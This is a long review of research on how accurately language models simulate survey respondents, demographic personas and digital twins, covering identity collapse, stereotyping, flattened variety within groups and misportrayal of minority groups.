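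These tests don't show whether a model lacks information about the neglected identity or has it but doesn't use it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied this question in Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 169 pairs of identities from Pew surveys. For each type of pair, such as race with party, Robbani compared the distances between groups' real opinions with the distances between those groups in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In the best locations in the model, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income. For race with religion, it was only 0.21 to 0.32.

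The model barely used this information. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its predicted answers by less than 2 percent of their error. A simple statistical model that used the activations directly came 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the language model's own answers did, but it barely predicted how the groups ranked on any particular question. The results suggest that some of the loss happens between storing the information and answering, at least in this language model. But its answers hardly changed even when the whole identity did, so it makes little use of the persona as a whole, which is a more general failure than keeping one identity and dropping another.

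### Error, noise and rare combinations

If models lose some of a persona's identities, they should simulate people with several identities less accurately. GPT-4o-mini's average error did rise as Rennard and Xypolopoulos added identities, but so did the noise in the survey, which they measured as the distance between random halves of the same real group.

| Identities stated | GPT-4o-mini's error | Distance between halves of real groups |
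|---|---|---|
| One | 0.212 | 0.079 |
| Two | 0.238 | 0.120 |
| Three | 0.269 | 0.147 |

The error rose by 0.057 and the noise by 0.068. The researchers conclude, after accounting for noise, that extra identities neither improve nor harm accuracy.

How much the error changes as identities are combined depends on the correction for noise. Subtracting the full distance between halves of a group leaves an error of 0.133 for one identity and 0.122 for three. But that distance is about twice the noise floor, and subtracting half of it leaves about 0.17 and 0.20, a small increase. The right correction may lie in between, because the researchers could split only groups of at least 40 people, while the error also covers noisier groups of 20 to 39. Noise explains a large part of the apparent increase in error for combined identities, but perhaps not all of it.

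The same problem affects the claim that rare combinations are especially hard to simulate. To measure rarity, the researchers divided the share of people who have both identities by the share expected if the two were unrelated:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A value below 1 means the combination is rarer than expected. The rarest profiles, such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans, had the highest errors before correction for noise. The error for Republican atheists was 0.277. The researchers attributed 0.099 of this to noise, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical profiles. Across all profiles, typical combinations had slightly higher corrected errors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.13.

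This kind of subtraction can remove too much, especially from small groups, so it could hide a real increase in error for rare combinations. The researchers' other check avoids this problem because it makes no correction and uses only groups with at least 100 respondents. Rarity and error were almost unrelated in those groups, with a correlation of 0.04, but this check leaves out many of the rarest groups. Together, the checks remove most of the evidence that rare combinations are harder to simulate, but they do not prove that rare combinations are as easy to simulate as common ones.

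Identity collapse seems to have contributed little to the error. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos correctly added GPT-4o-mini's separate answers for each identity, the average error for pairs was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 for the model's own answers for the pairs. When they applied the same formula to the real survey results for each identity, the error fell to 0.062. That error is low partly because the respondents overlap, since Black Republicans are also counted among Black adults and among Republicans. With separate halves of the sample, the error was 0.106, still below the distance of 0.134 between two halves of the same group.

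The main problem is therefore that models are wrong about each identity on its own, so combining their answers properly would not help much. A researcher who already has survey results for Black adults, Republicans and the whole country can estimate Black Republicans' opinions more accurately by adding each group's difference from the national result to that result than by asking GPT-4o-mini. Multilevel regression, a standard method for estimating opinion in small groups, relies on a similar principle.

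More capable models have reduced this error, but they are no better at combining identities. GPT-5.5's error was 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but its rate of collapse was about the same. As models become more accurate about single identities, collapse could make up a larger share of the remaining error.

### Personas that defy a stereotype

An earlier experiment did find that models were clearly worse at simulating unusual combinations. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models to write statements as "incongruous" personas, meaning people who hold an opinion that is less common in their group, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such people are common, since 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the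 ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Each persona combined an opinion from Pew's surveys with one of six identities: liberal, conservative, Black, white, male or female. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, wrote 50 statements per persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt or the opposite one. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters.

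| Topic | No identity stated | Opinion common in the group | Opinion uncommon in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The figures are the average share of statements that supported the requested opinion. Averaged over the three topics, models supported that opinion 9.7 percentage points less often when it was uncommon in the group. Adding an identity that fitted the opinion made almost no difference, so the gap arises because identities that didn't fit it made models less likely to follow the instruction. Sometimes a model wrote in favour of the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt stated the opposite.

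GPT-3.5 did much better on race and gender, where it expressed the requested opinion at least 98 percent of the time for both kinds of persona. On politics, its rate fell from 100 to 83.5 percent. It usually followed the prompt, but it wrote the least varied statements of the seven models, giving everyone with the same persona much the same views.

Small survey samples cannot explain Liu and colleagues' result, though Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest they may explain earlier reports of a penalty for unusual personas. Liu and colleagues used the survey to choose the opinions, but they scored each statement against the opinion in the prompt, not against the answers of a small human group, so the score contains no sampling noise from rare respondents.

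The experiments probably disagree because they set different tasks. For a liberal who supports military spending, the prompt states the opinion and the model only has to express it. For a Black Republican answering a Pew question, the prompt gives no opinion, so the model has to estimate one. A model can fail at the first task by falling back on a stereotype of liberals. It can fail at the second by misjudging Republicans in general, which would affect its answers for typical and unusual Republicans alike.

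The choice of questions also matters. Liu and colleagues picked opinions on which the groups differed most, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos averaged over whole surveys, including many questions on which being both Black and Republican creates no conflict. A closer test of the same claim would compare typical and rare pairs only on questions where the two identities pull opinion in opposite directions. The models in the 2024 experiment are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at following an instruction that conflicts with a stereotype.

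### Models that rate people instead of speaking as them

Some research on combined identities asks models to describe groups rather than speak as members of them. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested five open models as substitutes for human participants in research on stereotypes. The models and 193 people rated 50 intersectional groups. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women, among other marginalised groups, more negatively than people did, and rated groups such as white, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively.

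Khan and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between human and model ratings, then used their Fidelity Parity Ratio to compare how closely the two matched across subgroups. For all five models, the ratio fell below four-fifths on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. US employment regulators use the same threshold as a rule of thumb, treating a group's hiring rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's.

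The average distance was 1.5 to 2 times a human baseline of about 0.32. However, that baseline compares people's ratings of different traits, not the ratings from random halves of the raters.

The study tests how well a model simulates people who hold stereotypes about the 50 groups, and its results are a warning for researchers who want to simulate raters. It does not measure how well a model simulates members of those groups. A model could exaggerate the public's prejudice against Black transgender women and still predict those women's own answers well, or it could reproduce the prejudice accurately and predict their answers poorly.

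Rahul and colleagues also had models rate people, and their results at first seem to contradict identity collapse. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of imaginary Indians, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. Thirteen open models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. The researchers then tested whether the ratings for 738 pairs of identities differed from the sum of the identities' separate effects. Only 3.0 percent of pairs did on average when they combined the items into nine traits, and 7.5 percent did when they analysed the items individually.

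Many earlier audits counted a combination as intersectional if its ratings were further from a reference group's than those for either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues explain that this is misleading because two separate effects can produce a greater distance just by being added. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, adding the two effects puts a Muslim woman √(3² + 4²) = 5 points away. In artificial data with no true interactions, one version of this rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs.

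Their finding that the effects of most identities add up can be compatible with collapse. Suppose a model uses only one of the six identities in each description and picks it at random. On average, each identity will then shift the ratings by a sixth of its full effect, and these smaller shifts will still add up. To detect this, the researchers would have needed to measure each identity's full effect with descriptions that stated only that identity. Their strict test could also have missed small interactions.

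The exceptions were mostly in a few combinations. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted in every model. With the main prompt wording, a typical model gave queer transgender people 0.28 points less anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels predicted. This effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Caste and class also interacted in 12 of the 13 models when the researchers changed only those two labels. Models rated poor, working-class Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, as more conscientious and less extraverted than the separate effects of caste and class predicted.

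### How far the evidence on collapse extends

No independent replication of Rennard and Xypolopoulos seems to have appeared, and the Indian study is not one. Their evidence comes from closed questions in English-language surveys of one country. Opinions may combine differently in countries where caste, language or region divides people more than party does, and nobody has yet run the same test against surveys from one of them.

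The survey answers date from 2017 to 2021, but the prompts did not tell the models which year to simulate, so some of the measured error may be real change in opinion. This matters less for the contest, which compares the pattern of a model's errors for a pair of identities with the patterns for each identity alone.

The study was also exploratory, so the researchers had not committed to their analyses before seeing the data. They repeated the main analysis on alternate waves and found collapse rates of 77.8 and 78.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The two sets of waves had different questions, so the result is unlikely to depend on a particular set of questions. But many of the respondents were the same, and a test with different people would be stronger.

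## Simulations of particular individuals

A digital twin's prompt contains one person's interview or past answers, so two people with the same demographic profile get different twins, even though they would get the same persona prompt. If models misjudge minorities because a demographic label contains too little information, personal data should narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In one study, interviews narrowed the racial and ideological gaps. But later studies found that twins still rely heavily on demographics, predict individuals poorly and misstate many differences between groups.

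### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans, recruited to match the country on characteristics such as age, race, education and political ideology. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours about their life and views on society. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

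The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey and answered them again two weeks later. They repeated their answers 81.25 percent of the time, and the simulations matched their original answers 68.85 percent of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. The score was 0.71 when the prompt contained only age, gender, race and ideology, and 0.70 when it contained a short self-description by the participant instead. When 80 percent of each interview was randomly deleted, the score was 0.79.

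Scores can exceed 1. Suppose a person has a 70 percent chance of answering yes and a 30 percent chance of answering no each time they are asked a question. Two of their answers will match only 58 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 70 percent of the time and score 0.70/0.58, or about 1.21.

To compare groups, Park and colleagues subtracted the accuracy for the worst-predicted group from the accuracy for the best-predicted group. If a simulation matched 70 percent of answers in one racial group, 66 percent in a second and 62 percent in a third, the gap would be 8 points. On the survey, a personality test and a set of economic games, the racial and ideological gaps were smaller with interviews than with demographics alone. Gender gaps were small whatever the prompt contained.

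This measure depends only on the two most extreme groups, and sampling noise tends to inflate it. Individual accuracy on the survey had a standard deviation of 6 points, so the average for a group of 30 people would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Some of that noise cancels out when researchers compare two prompts on the same people, but a small reduction in a racial gap could still be due to chance.

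### Twins built from hundreds of past answers

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,784 members of a US panel who had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The participants completed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. To create each person's digital twin, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 that person's earlier answers, then asked it the same new questions.

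| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Random answers would score 0.629. The researchers calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another. The earlier answers improved the correlation but did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographics alone did. Wang's simulations of Europeans from shorter profiles did even worse, with a median within-country correlation of at most 0.028.

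The twins also answered much like demographic personas. Their answers differed from those of the demographics-only simulations by an average of 13 percent of the scale, and from those of the real people by 25 percent. Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness switched off.

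Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The analysis included race, but the article's stated findings do not cover whether accuracy differed by race.

The researchers did not repeat this analysis for the demographics-only simulations, so it does not show whether personal data narrowed or widened the gaps. Some of the pattern may also come from a general lack of variety in the twins' answers, which varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If twins tend to give middling answers, they will score well for people with middling views without capturing anything personal about them.

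### The average answer as a baseline

The simulations with no personal information were nearly as accurate as the twins, which suggests that much of a twin's accuracy comes from predicting what people generally say. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. If the average rating is 60 out of 100 and someone gives 75, the deviation is +15. A model that predicts 60 for everyone may have a small average error without explaining any of the deviations.

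Ahn and colleagues reanalysed simulations from four datasets. In the data from the 19 studies, twins given all the earlier answers explained 4.4 percent of the variation in deviations, compared with 2.2 percent for twins given only demographics and 0.1 percent for those given no personal information. In the panel's original survey, twins explained 5.3 percent.

People's own inconsistency accounts for only part of this failure. Participants in the original survey answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 percent of the variation in deviations was stable. The twin therefore explained only about 9 percent of the variation that a perfect predictor could have explained.

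Of the 61.2 points of stable variation, 6.4 came from a general tendency to give high or low answers, and the other 54.8 came from how a person responded to a particular question. The twin recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part and did much better on ten policy questions than on the others. Some of the information it missed was already in the data. A conventional regression trained on the same personal records and on other participants' answers to each question explained 15.4 percent of the variation in the original survey and 9.0 percent in the 19 studies.

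Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the original survey, the average answer reached 92.6 percent of people's retest accuracy and the language model reached 89.0 percent. Park and colleagues' 85 percent is not directly comparable with these percentages because they scored exact matches. They also compared interviews mainly with other prompts, so it is unclear how well the most common answer to each question would have done.

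Models can lose individual variety in other kinds of data too. In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, personas based on Amazon users' histories ranked products fairly well but covered only 4.6 to 9.4 percent of the range of real users' preferences.

A lookup table that Chen and colleagues built from real people's answers is a fairer baseline for a demographic persona. If too few people share the persona's characteristics, the table uses answers from a broader group or, as a last resort, the whole sample. If a model can't beat the table, researchers can learn just as much about individuals from existing survey results.

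The four models still failed to beat the table when near misses earned partial credit. On the US questions, a regression using the same demographic facts did better than both the models and the table, with 62 percent of answers correct. Chen and colleagues tested only demographic personas, but comparison with the table is at least as necessary for digital twins, since their personal data should give them an advantage over it.

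### Treating identity as destiny

The exaggerated influence of politics on confidence in banks was one case of what Chen and colleagues call treating identity as destiny. For each question, they measured it by comparing how much of the variation in answers lies between groups:

stereotyping index = share explained by group in the model − share explained by group in people.

The median index was positive for all four models on both surveys, and the larger models were no better than the smaller ones. The index can be positive even when a model is right about which answer is most common in each group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55 percent of the first and 45 percent of the second say yes. Group membership explains only 1 percent of the variation in answers. If a model gives everyone their group's most common answer, everyone in the first group will say yes and everyone in the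 second will say no, so membership will explain 100 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the simulation could identify the group that holds an opinion most strongly. Using single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, it picked the wrong group in 50 percent of the US comparisons and 72 percent of those from the World Values Survey. These rates are hard to interpret because real groups sometimes barely differ, and a small simulated sample can change which one comes first. But some errors were far too large to explain this way. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while the simulated ones differed by 74.

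Chance inflates this index in small samples, which is a bigger problem for the results by country. Each question had only about 91 simulated respondents, spread across as many as 63 countries, so chance alone could make country appear to explain most of the variation.

### Adding a profile to a person's own answers

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested what a demographic profile adds when the model already has some of a person's answers. They used data from 1,000 respondents to a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 US respondents to an International Social Survey Programme survey on national identity. Each prompt contained eight of a respondent's real answers, either alone, with the respondent's own profile, or with a profile from elsewhere. The researchers then counted how many differences between real groups also appeared in the simulation, including only differences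 of at least 5 points that were unlikely to be sampling noise.

| Profile added to the eight answers | Pew group differences reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| Respondent's own, 15 facts | 41.8% |
| Respondent's own, 10 facts | 40.0% |
| Another respondent's, 15 facts | 11.6% |
| Random person's from census data, 10 facts | 12.9% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 facts | 18.0% |

The figures are medians for eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Only the respondent's own profile improved comparisons between groups, and someone else's made them worse than no profile. For the overall response distribution, it hardly mattered whose profile the model received. Without a profile, the simulated distributions were 22 to 51 points from the real ones, and adding the respondent's own profile typically reduced that distance by less than a point. The respondent's own profile also reduced the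 error in predicting individual answers by only 3 percent on the Pew survey and 1 percent on the other survey.

Adding personal answers to the profile made little difference. Seven of the models reproduced 40.4 percent of the Pew group differences when given only the respondent's profile, and 41.8 percent when also given eight of the respondent's past answers. This result gives little reason to expect that a few personal answers will correct how a model portrays a group, though a two-hour interview contains far more than eight answers.

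To find out where the simulated differences came from, Wang and colleagues gave the model each respondent's real answers with a randomly chosen respondent's profile. 36 percent of the Pew differences appeared when they grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt, but only 12 percent did when they grouped them by respondents' real characteristics. For example, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. The simulated gap was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt and 2 points when grouped by actual income. Researchers who check only whether twins reproduce known group differences could therefore mistake the model's response to a label for information about the person.

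The simulations preserved some group differences much better than others. The researchers separated questions about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, from questions about their attitudes, such as what the government should do.

| Groups compared by | Circumstances reproduced | Attitudes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% |
| Income | 83% | 42% |
| Education | 84% | 28% |
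| Marital status | 71% | 27% |
| Age | 59% | 23% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% |

These percentages combine the eleven models' results on the Pew survey when the prompt included the respondent's own profile. A regression given the same profiles and past answers reproduced 75 to 86 percent of the attitude differences in every row. The regression had the advantage of also learning from other respondents' answers to the question, but its success rules out survey noise as the main reason the models failed. Comparisons by race had suggested the exploratory split between circumstances and attitudes, so the race results are not an independent test of it.

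The models reproduced more of the differences between racial groups than between religious groups, but they still missed some large ones. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even when the prompt included race.

Models sometimes reversed the difference between religious groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models simulated atheists as more likely to say this. In the survey on national identity, six models wrongly simulated people of Mexican origin as less likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American.

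Newer and larger models did better, but the best reproduced only about 60 percent of the Pew differences. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reproduced 58.5 percent. Wang and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30 respondents and did not test combinations of identities, such as Black Republicans.

Simulated differences between groups were typically only about a fifth of their real size, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding of exaggeration. Different methods explain part of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues used the probability of every answer and measured the distance between groups. Chen and colleagues' index measures the share of variation between groups, which also rises when simulated people within each group are too alike. Asking for a single answer can exaggerate differences further. But the index was also positive when models gave probabilities, so the different questions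 and prompts probably matter too.

### Individual accuracy and fairness between groups

A simulation can be equally accurate about the individuals in two groups and still misrepresent the overall opinion of one group. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom support a policy, and the twins are right about 80 people in each. In the first group, the twins are wrong about ten supporters and ten opponents, so simulated support is still 50 percent. In the second group, all 20 errors turn supporters into opponents, so simulated support falls to 30 percent.

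Unequal accuracy does not prove that a model is biased against a group either. For example, people in one group might repeat 85 percent of their answers when asked again, and people in another 75 percent. If their twins match 68 and 60 percent of their answers, normalised accuracy is 0.80 for both groups, and the 8-point gap may come from how consistently people answer. The gap still matters if a researcher uses twins to fill in missing answers, because the second group will receive more wrong ones. An average over all twins would hide the gap if the second group were small.

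## Generated text compared with what group members say

Most of the studies described so far scored multiple-choice answers. Two people can choose the same answer for different reasons, so a model can match a group's response distribution and still write things that few members of the group would say. Free text lets researchers check whose voice a model imitates, which topics it brings up and how much simulated members of a group differ from one another.

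In an early comparison, *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky asked models to imagine being, for example, an Asian woman and to describe themselves. They compared the results with descriptions from a 2022 study in which Black and white Americans described themselves, both as they were and as if they were of another race. The generated descriptions contained more stereotyping than the human ones.

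### Group members and their imitators

A model misportrays a group when it gives the group the views or voice that outsiders attribute to it. Outsiders' imitations of the group can be used to test for this, because a misportraying model's answers should resemble the imitations more than the group's own answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, expected this result because online text that names an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members.

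The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, 100 people with the identity answered as themselves, and 100 people without it answered as they thought someone with it would. The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, and included four combinations, such as Black women. In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, and collected 100 answers per persona from each model.

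The study had nine questions, six of which compared models with people.

- One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today.
- Two asked for political opinions, on topics that an earlier survey had linked most closely to the identity. For age, these were immigration and criminal justice.
- Three were labelling or rewriting tasks, which the researchers used only for race and gender. Racial personas judged whether messages were offensive, and gender personas rephrased complaints in a positive way.

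The other three questions tested whether personas add variety to tasks such as brainstorming, and had no human comparison.

Before comparing the answers, the researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman". They then measured the distance between answers in six ways. Four measures compared the texts, either by shared words or by sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The other two compared ratings of the answers on a five-point scale, such as conservative to liberal. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for the question about being a member of the group and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how many of these found the model's answers significantly closer to the imitators' answers than to the group members' own.

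| Persona | Being a member of the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 of 48 |

Only non-binary people and people with impaired vision had a majority on both kinds of question. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The prompt's examples of impaired vision included colour blindness, which doesn't prevent people from seeing crowds.

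### Where the misportrayal claim failed

Wang and colleagues report no such majority for the other eleven identities, which include Black people, Asian people, Black women and Black men. This seriously limits the claim, because the test works best when group members and imitators answer differently, and they differed most clearly for identities such as Black people and Black women. For many other identities, the two sets of human answers did not differ significantly, so a model's being closer to one set means little.

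The labelling and rewriting tasks showed no misportrayal of any group. Misportrayal in this study did not follow group size, and the strongest evidence of it on any question was for white people, the majority in the country. The researchers suggest this is because white Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it.

The positive results are far too frequent to be chance alone, since models with no real leaning would produce fewer than one positive result in 24 comparisons. But the comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same 200 people, and anything unusual about those people would affect the results for every model.

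Chatbots may also have written some of the "human" answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and estimated how many participants in each had used a chatbot. The estimates were eight for people imitating women and none for women themselves, and six for people imitating non-binary people and two for non-binary participants. The suspected answers stayed in the data. Two of the six measures compare each generated answer only with the nearest human answer, which is likely to be a chatbot's if the set contains any. This could explain some of the apparent misportrayal of women and non-binary people.

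A difference in variety could have the same effect. For embeddings scaled to a length of 1, the average cosine distance between a model's answers and a group's answers is

½ × (*D* + *V*ₘ + *V*₉),

where *D* is the squared distance between the two sets' average positions, *V*ₘ is the variance of the model's answers and *V*₉ is the variance of the group's. Suppose the model's average position is equally far from both human sets, with *D* = 0.10, and its own variance is 0.30. If people describing their own lives have a variance of 0.60 and imitators have 0.50, the distances are 0.50 and 0.45. The model would count as closer to the imitators only because imitators wrote more uniform answers.

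Comparing average ratings on the five-point scale avoids this problem, but people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. A difference in how they used the scale could have moved a model's average closer to either group's.

### Less variety in every group

The evidence that models flatten differences within groups is stronger. Wang and colleagues found that answers from all four models varied less than human answers, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When the question was about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one non-binary participant described using both "he" and "they".

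This loss affected white men as well as minorities, so it is not in itself a gap between groups. The researchers argue that it does more harm to marginalised groups, because others have long portrayed them as all alike. That could be true even if the models flattened every group equally.

All four models are now several generations old. The two later studies described next compare newer models with human writing and add evidence about topics and variety. Neither collected outsiders' imitations, so they cannot show whether newer models still sound more like outsiders than like group members.

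### Racial markers in self-descriptions

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, such as what their average day is like. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to each participant. The prompts gave four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, country of birth and relationship status. The study compared 9,072 answers from the resulting 1,512 personas with 756 human answers.

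An earlier version of the paper, *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), includes an African American woman's answer to "Please describe yourself" and the answer GPT-4o gave when provided with her full profile. She is in her early fifties, manages engineering projects and has never married. She began, "I am a single parent of 5 children", then wrote about volunteering as a patient advocate, her poor health and her wish to keep working. GPT-4o wrote about being the only woman and person of colour in the room and concluded, "I learned early on to stand strong in the face of adversity."

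The model could not have known about the children or the illness, but it could have invented similar everyday details. It wrote about race and gender instead. When given less information, it relied on race even more. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a persona of a Black woman of about 50 who talked about gospel music, tough love and natural hair care. The 2025 version of the paper lists that text under the prompt that gave only race.

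To find such patterns across all the texts, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked for "marked" words, which are significantly more common in one racial group's texts than in white people's. The score for each word is

(log odds in the group's texts − log odds in white texts) / √(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the word's counts in the two sets of texts. The researchers first add a background count from the whole collection to each, so that rare words do not stand out by chance. A score above 1.96 counts as distinctive.

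Suppose a word appears 60 times in 100,000 words for one group and 10 times in 100,000 for white people. Leaving out the background count, its score is about 5.2. In texts a tenth as long, with counts of 6 and 1, the same sixfold difference scores only 1.7, too low for the word to count as marked. There were twelve times as many generated texts as human ones, so it is fairer to compare which words stand out than how many. The table gives a selection from the ten most marked words in each list. The researchers drew up the same kind of list for white people.

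| Group | Marked in generated texts | Marked in human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, friends |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, God, design |
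| White | Midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, children |

The full lists for generated text also contain racial labels such as "Black", "Asian" and "Latino". These are weak evidence of stereotyping, because the prompt stated the persona's race, while nobody asked the participants to write about theirs. "Kimchi" and "abuela", the Spanish for grandmother, are better evidence because they were not in the prompt. The human lists also contain some language connected with race, such as "native". The published lists rank the words without giving their frequencies, so they establish that models over-use racial and cultural markers, but not by how much.

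*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. It argues that models should not produce descriptions that differ by race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that either is enough by itself to tell real people's self-descriptions apart. Its tests remove demographic words repeated from the prompt before checking for differences, which avoids the problem with racial labels.

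### Less variety for minorities than for white personas

Unlike the 2023 experiments, the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues suggests that generated text loses more variety for some racial groups than for others. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between pairs of texts from the same group. These are the scores when the prompt gave only race.

| Group | Human participants | Human texts | Generated texts | Difference |
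|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23 | 1.917 | 1.684 | 0.233 |
| Black | 28 | 1.878 | 1.388 | 0.490 |
| Asian | 26 | 1.857 | 1.110 | 0.747 |
| Hispanic | 21 | 1.974 | 1.190 | 0.784 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 22 | 1.905 | 1.101 | 0.804 |

The human texts were about equally varied in every group, so the gap comes almost entirely from the models. White personas lost some variety, Black personas lost about twice as much, and the other three groups lost more than three times as much.

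The published scores are higher than the paper's formula allows. The formula averages cosine distances, and this average cannot exceed about 1.05 for a set of more than 20 texts. The scores must therefore be on some other scale, and only comparisons between them are meaningful.

Results from prompts that gave only race also overstate the loss of variety for anyone who writes fuller prompts. Across all groups, the variety score was 1.621 with race alone, 1.713 with a full profile and 1.910 for people. The full profile therefore recovered about a third of the loss on average, but that average does not show whether it narrowed the gap between white and minority personas.

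The generated texts were also more cheerful than the participants' own. On one automatic measure of sentiment, which runs from −1 to 1, *A Tale of Two Identities* reports averages of 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The figures were 0.77 and 0.59 for white people, and 0.74 and 0.66 for Asians. The researchers call this benevolent bias, since filters that look for hostility can miss a stereotype expressed in flattering language about resilience and heritage. But the gap was larger for white people than for Asians, so it was not consistently larger for minorities.

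The researchers' collection method may have made the human texts plainer. Participants were supposed to answer six questions in no more than 30 minutes total, with at least 500 words for each, which would require writing 100 words a minute without a pause. People under that time pressure, which doesn't affect a model, may skip reflections on identity.

### Questions about Bangladesh

Studies of free text outside the United States are useful because simulating people there may require knowledge of local politics and history that a short persona prompt does not supply. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) tested seven models on eight Bangladeshi personas: a man, a woman, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian, a Buddhist, and a supporter of each of the country's two main parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh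 Nationalist Party (BNP). The two-sentence prompt named the persona and told the model to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

A sociologist wrote 100 questions, 40 on politics, 30 on gender and 30 on religion. The questions covered subjects such as the 1971 war of independence, women's legal rights, land disputes and the uprising of July 2024. People who identified with each persona answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then decided by majority vote whether each answer was good, meaning that it answered the question fully.

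Participants judged about 87 percent of the human answers good. GPT-5 was the best model at 61.7 percent, followed by GPT-4.1 at 56.9 percent, and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large was the worst at 37.3 percent. They also rated the personas on a seven-point scale. Human answers averaged 6.21 for credibility, compared with 5.48 for GPT-5 and 4.90 for Grok 3.

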